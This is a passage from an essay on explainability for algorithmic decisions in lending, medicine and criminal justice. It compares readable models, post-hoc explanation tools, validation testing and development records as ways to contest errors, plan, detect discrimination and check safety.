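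As with Taylor's eight factors, a letter could name any four of her seven unfavorable answers. No four of them are a sufficient reason for the refusal, because someone with those four answers could still say yes to the other eight questions and pass. It takes five to guarantee a refusal. As in Taylor's case, the remedy is to send her the whole rule and her score.

Conversely, a model can be unreadable as a whole and still have short reasons for each decision, like the decision tree with a million endpoints. Rudin's example model could have hundreds of conditions, such as having both a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts with missed payments, and it refuses anyone who meets at least one. Each condition an applicant meets is a sufficient reason for refusal, though an applicant who meets three will need to fix all of them. A lender that has to send short letters should therefore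 look for a model whose individual decisions have short reasons, which may not be the simplest model.

### Reasons added afterward

A company could instead keep an inscrutable model and use a tool such as LIME or SHAP to produce the reasons. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that this does not give people the reasons that laws demand. They cite a Canadian bill that would have required "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction".

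They compare these tools to a court clerk whose judge has just denied a prisoner parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had a high school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that he was turned down because he lacks one. The pattern is real, but it may have played no part in the judge's decision, so the prisoner could earn the diploma and be turned down again.

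Babic and Cohen discuss a different view from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who holds that a decision needs a legitimate justification, but not necessarily the reason that actually produced it. On this view, a bank could tell an applicant that her income was too low if that would have been an acceptable ground for refusing her. Babic and Cohen reply that people need the actual reason in order to plan. They accept that courts cannot demand this of judges, who may not know their own motives, but argue that a company does not have the same excuse because it can choose a model whose actual reasons are available.

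Their comparison somewhat understates what the tools can do. The clerk only looks at decisions the judge has already made, whereas LIME runs the model on altered versions of the case. A clerk who could ask the judge to decide the same case again, with the diploma added, would have much better evidence. A counterfactual that a company has checked by running its model also truly describes how the model decides, so it seems to meet Babic and Cohen's standard. Their criticism applies best when people use an approximation on cases too different from the one it was fitted to.

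Babic and Cohen would make readable models the default and allow a more complex, inscrutable model only with evidence that it is worth using. For allocating donor organs and for criminal justice, they would accept a less accurate model to get the actual reasons for its decisions.

### Testing as a substitute

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should judge AI models in a similar way. According to Grote's account of the argument, medical knowledge of causes is so incomplete that explanations often mislead, so hospitals should look for evidence that a model improves patients' health, preferably from a randomized trial. Breast cancer surgery supports this caution about explanations. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning,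 until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

Grote objects that trial results for a model are less likely to hold elsewhere than trial results for a drug. He cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many images unusable. A hospital can deal with this by testing the model on its own patients and equipment, but it has to keep testing as conditions change.

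His other objection is that good overall performance may not show that a model is reliable in an individual case. Suppose a model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. It could be right for 92% of 950 patients and only 52% of the other 50, who have a rare condition. A patient with that condition who is told that the model is 90% accurate would be seriously misled.

Testers can report accuracy for smaller groups, which would expose this problem. The result is still an average, but so is the evidence for most drugs, and patients reasonably rely on that evidence. A faithful reason would not establish that the model was right about her either. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend checking whether equally accurate models disagree, and such disagreement is better evidence that the model might be wrong.

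These replies work better in medicine than in lending. A patient and her doctor both want the diagnosis to be correct, so evidence of accuracy is most of what she needs. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know what counted against her and what she could do about it. She can't learn either from the lender's accuracy rate, even if it is excellent for people like her.

### Records of how developers built the model

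Selbst and Barocas accept that validation is essential but consider it insufficient, because it leaves out the choices behind a model. They want developers to record their goals and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how staff use its output, none of which need appear in the model itself. For example, one lender might train its model to predict default and another to predict profit. A lender might automatically refuse anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 50%, while a credit union might have a loan officer review everyone between 40% and 60%.

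They imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and rejects Black applicants at a higher rate. The applicants sue, and the lender has to show a legitimate business need for the data. If the court asks why social media activity should predict repayment, the engineer can say only that it does. But the team's records might show that they tested the model with and without the data and found that including it reduced the racial gap. Those results would be a relevant defense, and nobody could have learned them by reading the model.

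The record could be a public impact statement that also lists the options the developers rejected, or a private file that regulators and courts can demand. Either could omit the model's formula to protect trade secrets. A company has a motive to describe its choices favorably, so the private version depends on someone being able to question the engineers. Selbst and Barocas also concede that some models will remain hard to justify or condemn even with full records.

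### Which response fits which purpose

To contest an error, a person mainly needs to see the data about her and how the decision changes when that data is corrected. Rudin notes that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes affected bail decisions. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A shorter form prevents many errors and makes the rest easier to find. Even if the model is too complex to understand, the company can rerun her case with the correct entry. Validation and development records do not help her contest this kind of error, because a model can pass every test and still receive the wrong data about her.

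A readable rule is usually the most helpful thing for someone who wants a different outcome next time. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that divides an applicant's admission test score by 100, divides her college grade average by 2, and admits her if the sum exceeds 3.5. An applicant with a test score of 165 and a grade average of 3.6 gets 3.45. She can work out that she needs either a test score of 171 or a grade average above 3.7, and choose whichever is easier. But Babic and Cohen acknowledge that if the rule had 10,000 inputs, it would no longer help her plan. She would then be better off with a few counterfactuals that the school promised to honor, or with a local explanation guaranteed to hold for the changes she is considering.

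Detecting discrimination requires comparing decisions about many people. Babic and Cohen describe a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never applies that standard to white defendants. Each stated reason looks acceptable, and only the pattern across cases reveals the problem. An auditor can look for such patterns in any model's results, even if the model itself isn't readable. A readable model makes it easier to see which features produced a gap between groups, and development records can show whether the company knew of an alternative with a smaller gap.

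An explanation fitted to a system's results can mislead an auditor. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race at all, only features correlated with it, such as age and criminal history. The approximation could not show which features COMPAS used, although a racial gap in COMPAS's results would matter either way.

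Testing under realistic conditions comes first in checking safety, since no one could have discovered the effect of a Thai hospital's lighting by reading the model. But testing can miss a serious flaw. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicting which pneumonia patients would die rated people with asthma as lower risk. This matched the hospitals' records because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Using the prediction to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. More tests on the same kind of records would have confirmed the prediction, but a doctor reading a rule that lowered the risk score for asthma would probably have questioned it.
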